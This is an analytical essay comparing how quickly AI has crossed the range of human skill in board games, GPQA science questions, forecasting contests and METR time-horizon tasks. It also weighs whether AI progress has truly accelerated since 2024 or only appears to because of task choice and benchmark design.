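AI took decades to cross the range of human skill in games first programmed in the 1950s and 1960s, but only a few years in most of the tasks it entered after 2010. Since 2024 AI has improved faster at mathematics and programming, which may have shortened the latest crossings. Most of the trend predates 2024 and has other causes. The recent cases cover narrower ranges of skill, and slow crossings that began recently are not on the lists because they have not finished.

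### The crossings in order of entry

The table below groups the 17 finished cases by the earliest year AI could have entered the human range. The figures are midpoints of the possible crossing times, in years.

| Earliest possible entry | Tasks | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 to 1968 | Chess 43.5, checkers 37.5, Go 33.5 | 37.5 |
| 1974 to 1977 | Shogi 25.5, backgammon 19, Scrabble 10.5, Othello 10 | 14.75 |
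| 1996 to 2008 | Retinopathy 20, StarCraft 20, limit hold'em 14, text summarisation 14, *Jeopardy!* 2.5 | 14 |
| 2011 to 2024 | Visual art 7, ImageNet 5, technical tests for language models 3, GPQA 1, Mathematical Olympiad 1 | 3 |

The median falls from 37.5 years to 3, but it hardly changes between the second group and the third, which began more than twenty years later. The first two groups contain only board games, timed from beginner to best human, while the last two contain only other tasks, timed over just part of that range. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the date from that of the task.

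The board games can at least be compared with one another, and those programmed later had shorter crossings. This doesn't show that the later programs improved faster. Programs for checkers, backgammon, Othello and probably Scrabble had all passed the best humans by the late 1990s. If computers became powerful enough for all four in about 1995, a game first programmed in 1951 would have a crossing of up to 44 years, and one first programmed in 1977 a crossing of up to 18, simply because the second crossing would leave out 26 years when computers were too slow.

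Some cases don't fit the trend. Othello programs may have crossed the human range in only about five years, starting in 1977, and machines also crossed it quickly in arithmetic. Bridge programs still haven't finished crossing it after at least 28 years, and robots may not even have entered the human range in handling everyday objects.

### GPQA Diamond, from non-expert to expert

A fairer way to time a crossing is to use one unchanging test that both non-experts and experts have taken, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34 per cent right, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Experts in the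 field got 65 per cent.

GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions, chosen because experts had answered them correctly and most non-experts had not. This selection widens the human range. Non-experts scored only about 22 per cent on the subset, which is worse than guessing, so a program that picked answers at random would count as having entered the range. Their 34 per cent on the full set is a more sensible threshold. The selection probably also inflates the experts' score, which was 81.3 per cent on the subset, according to LabIndex, while a second group of experts scored 69.7.

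AI-Radar lists Diamond scores for several models from 2024 and 2025. Together with GPT-4's score when the test came out, they give these dates:

| Threshold | Human score, per cent | First model known to have passed it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts | 34 | GPT-4, 39 | Released March 2023, tested November 2023 |
| Second group of experts | 69.7 | o1, 77.3 | Announced September 2024 |
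| Original experts | 81.3 | o3, 87.7 | Announced December 2024, released April 2025 |

Two other models, Claude 3 Opus (50.4 per cent) and GPT-4o (53.6 per cent), scored between the thresholds in the first half of 2024. The crossing took 10 months if measured from GPT-4's first test to o1's announcement, or 25 months if measured from GPT-4's release to o3's. Counted in calendar years, it took one or two. It could have taken longer, because an older model might also have beaten 34 per cent.

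The non-experts had web access, which made them harder to beat than people working from memory, so a model that beat them had probably already passed an unaided layperson. The expert scores come from people answering in their own field, whereas the model had to answer in all three.

Since then, the test has had little room left to show improvement. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* lists 93.2 per cent for the best model of December 2025 and 94.4 for the best of March 2026. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8 per cent of the questions may be invalid. Someone who answered all the valid questions correctly and guessed on the others would score

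0.92 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 94 per cent.

### Forecasting, where nobody knows the answers yet

Predicting world events is a useful second case because the answers don't exist yet, so they can't be leaked or memorised. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs seasonal contests between AI programs and its professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of the ten best programs with a team of ten professionals on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

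| Season | Programs' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The programs closed almost the entire gap in about a year, after four seasons without visible progress. The professionals' remaining lead is far too small to be statistically significant. But four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program in the summer, and a team of all 274 programs scored −12.1. AI had matched a team of strong forecasters but was still within the range of human skill.

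Other evidence supports the date. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced probable parity with skilled human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench, in July 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI now equals or beats the top human forecasters. Wilson's figures support the claim that AI equals them, but not yet the claim that it beats them.

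The Metaculus contest has a high human threshold but no low one, so it can't show how long the whole crossing took, only that the last part of the gap closed quickly. Chess programs took at least a decade to close their last 300 Elo points to the top grandmasters, though nobody has worked out how that distance compares with 20 points on Metaculus.

### Has progress itself sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI ability:

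- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks;
- METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete half the time;
- an index of several mathematics tests;
- an index made from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each record, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. A more flexible curve nearly always fits known data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted them to the early part of a record, checked how well they predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

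On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for older language models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. They started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the older models. Several other accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

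WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggested this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. WeirdML also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change could easily go unnoticed. Epoch AI warned that the other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train on the results, so progress may not have sped up in other areas.

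METR's time horizons use a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes skilled people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works.

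| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019, estimated in January 2026 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Models since 2023, estimated in January 2026 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 estimate | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first two rows come from METR (2026), and the last from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours by November 2026. That is

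log₂(27) ≈ 4.8 doublings

in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is a little slower than their estimate, but the newest figures also come from a harder set of tasks. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already noticed the shortening, with doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. METR has human times for only about 230 tasks, and METR (2026) said that the mixture of tasks alone often leaves a model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent. Doubling times depend on the ratio between horizons, so an error that affects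 every task equally cancels out. Errors would not cancel out if METR's strongest workers had done the longest tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

AI does much worse on less tidy work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated from benchmark scores that the best AI of September 2026 could complete tasks of 26.7 hours with 80 per cent reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for real research tasks inside the company. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure had grown far more slowly since June than the benchmark trend implied. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If tasks like these have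 a range of human skill, AI has not finished crossing it.

A second speed-up may have followed the one that Epoch AI found. METR examined research at Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the gain, though EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for this. Outsiders can't easily check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

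### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters did. AI reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected the 80 per cent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

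These misses show that AI improved faster than people expected, but not that its progress sped up. Forecasters would also have underestimated steady progress if they had expected it to slow down. Todd thinks something like this happened. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed about halfway between the old pace and the new one, and the new pace continued. Todd had also misread low scores, treating a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as tiny when it was as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20.

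At least one forecast predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own unusually aggressive scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

### Faster progress and the width of the range

Faster progress shortens a crossing only if the human range stays equally wide on the same measure, because

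crossing time = width of the human range / pace of progress.

Suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index used to rise by 6 points a year and now rises by 14, roughly its pace since September 2024. AI would need 40 months to cross a human range 20 points wide at the old pace and 17 months at the new one. But if the next task has a human range 47 points wide, AI would need 40 months even at the new pace. Someone who compared that crossing with the first would see no change, although AI was improving more than twice as fast.

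Nobody has measured the width of the human range on the index for more than a few tests, and the human tiers on those tests are based on very few scores. Time horizons have a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a beginner can manage 3-minute tasks and an expert 30-minute ones, AI will cross that range quickly whatever its overall rate of progress.

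Fithian's result doesn't explain away the recent growth. The horizon had already reached about an hour by March 2025, so AI's gains since then have been on the harder part of the scale.

### Could one artefact explain several measures?

Three of Epoch AI's four measures sped up at about the same time, but they may share a flaw that makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. Developers design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so they wrote many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning when reasoning models appeared in 2024. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argued that this could make steady progress look like an acceleration.

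The mechanism is easiest to see in METR's tasks, which include both single software actions and longer jobs made up of many such actions. Suppose a job has ten steps, and AI's success rate on each step rises from 90 to 95 per cent. On single actions, the score goes up by only five points. On the whole job, it goes from

0.90¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent.

Once models can complete most of the single-action tasks, their scores depend mainly on the longer ones and rise faster, even if their skill at each step improves at the same rate as before. Lewis pointed out that the bend in METR's record comes at about the point where this shift happens.

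Something similar may affect the Epoch index. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so the same gain in ability raises scores more. The index estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should correct for this. But it also assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, and it penalises steep slopes, which makes the newer ones look flatter than they are. Without the penalty, Lewis found that the newer slopes were about twice as steep as the older ones. WeirdML, the only measure that showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark and doesn't combine old and new tests.

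Lewis called this evidence far from conclusive. If the index failed to correct for the steeper slopes at all, steady progress would look 1.5 to 2 times as fast, whereas Epoch AI found a factor of two to three. The flaw could therefore explain the whole acceleration at the low end of that range, but not at the high end. It can't account for the forecasting contests, where professionals answer the same new questions as the programs, or for open problems in mathematics, which weren't written to suit a model. Some of the speed-up is probably real, but that part may well be smaller than a factor of two. The newest doubling time of 3.6 months needs particular care because METR has just added a set of longer tasks, which creates another join.

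### Entering a task that nobody worked on

In the older cases, someone had to write a program for the task and improve it to a beginner's level before a crossing began. General-purpose models can enter the human range at a task that no developer has considered. GPT-4 had been out for eight months when GPQA was released, and it beat the skilled non-experts in the first published results. On Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's set of easy everyday questions, the best models already scored above the human raters when the test came out in November 2026. If the entry date is the date of the first test, that crossing would be recorded as zero years.

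The entry date can mean at least two things. It can be the year when someone first tested a model on the task, which depends mainly on when the test was written. It can also be the year when the first model able to pass the beginner threshold came out, which someone can find only by testing older models. That model may be older than the task. On GPQA the two dates are eight months apart, a large part of a crossing that took one or two years.

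General-purpose models also weaken the link between crossing time and the effort people put into a task. Checkers programs improved little for decades because few people worked on them. By contrast, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the leading forecasting systems as mostly ordinary models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a program that guides them through a long research process. Alexander put unmodified models about six months behind these specialised systems in November 2026. If that is right, AI would have reached the same level by mid-2027 even if nobody had built a forecasting system.

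One new model can cross the top of the human range at many tasks at once, so recent cases are not independent. The three shortest crossings in the last group are those on the technical tests, on GPQA and on the Mathematical Olympiad, and all three result in good part from the same general improvement in language models' reasoning. If they are counted as one case of about a year, the group has three cases: visual art at 7 years, ImageNet at 5 and language models at about 1. The group's median then rises from 3 years to 5.

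### How much can each explanation account for?

**Different tasks** account for a large part of the trend. In Elo terms, the gap between the skilled non-experts' 34 per cent on GPQA and the original experts' 81.3 is

400 × log₁₀[(0.813 / 0.187) / (0.34 / 0.66)] ≈ 371 points.

The human range in chess is 2,082 points, 5.6 times as wide as the range for science questions. AI took 49 years to cross it, 28 times as long as the 21 months from GPT-4's release to o3's announcement. The difference in width accounts for a factor of 5.6, and faster progress on science questions accounts for the remaining factor of 5. These conversions are crude, and progress may have been faster partly because science questions are easier to improve at than chess.

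**The cut-off in 2026** leaves out slow crossings that began recently, which lowers the median of the last group. It has little effect on the board games, because programs have had at least 49 years to cross the human range in each one. It also can't explain why there are any one-year crossings. Any crossings that fast in the 1960s would have finished long ago and could be on the lists. AI Impacts left out one fast crossing, arithmetic, and there may be others that nobody thought worth timing.

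Benchmark design affects only the cases that use benchmarks, nearly all of which are recent. If AI is already just below human level when a test is launched, the time to parity is short. Discarding questions that AI can answer also makes the climb from beginner to expert look short. But GPQA's developers chose the Diamond questions based on how people answered them, which widened the human range and probably made the crossing longer.

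**A real speed-up** can account only for changes since 2024, when progress on Epoch AI's measures accelerated, so it can't explain the short crossings on ImageNet and *Jeopardy!* years earlier. The two- to threefold acceleration Epoch AI found would shorten a three-year crossing to between 12 and 18 months, but only in fields like mathematics and programming, where it has been measured. Chess programs, which have the longest record on a single scale, improved at a roughly steady pace from 1993 to 2020.
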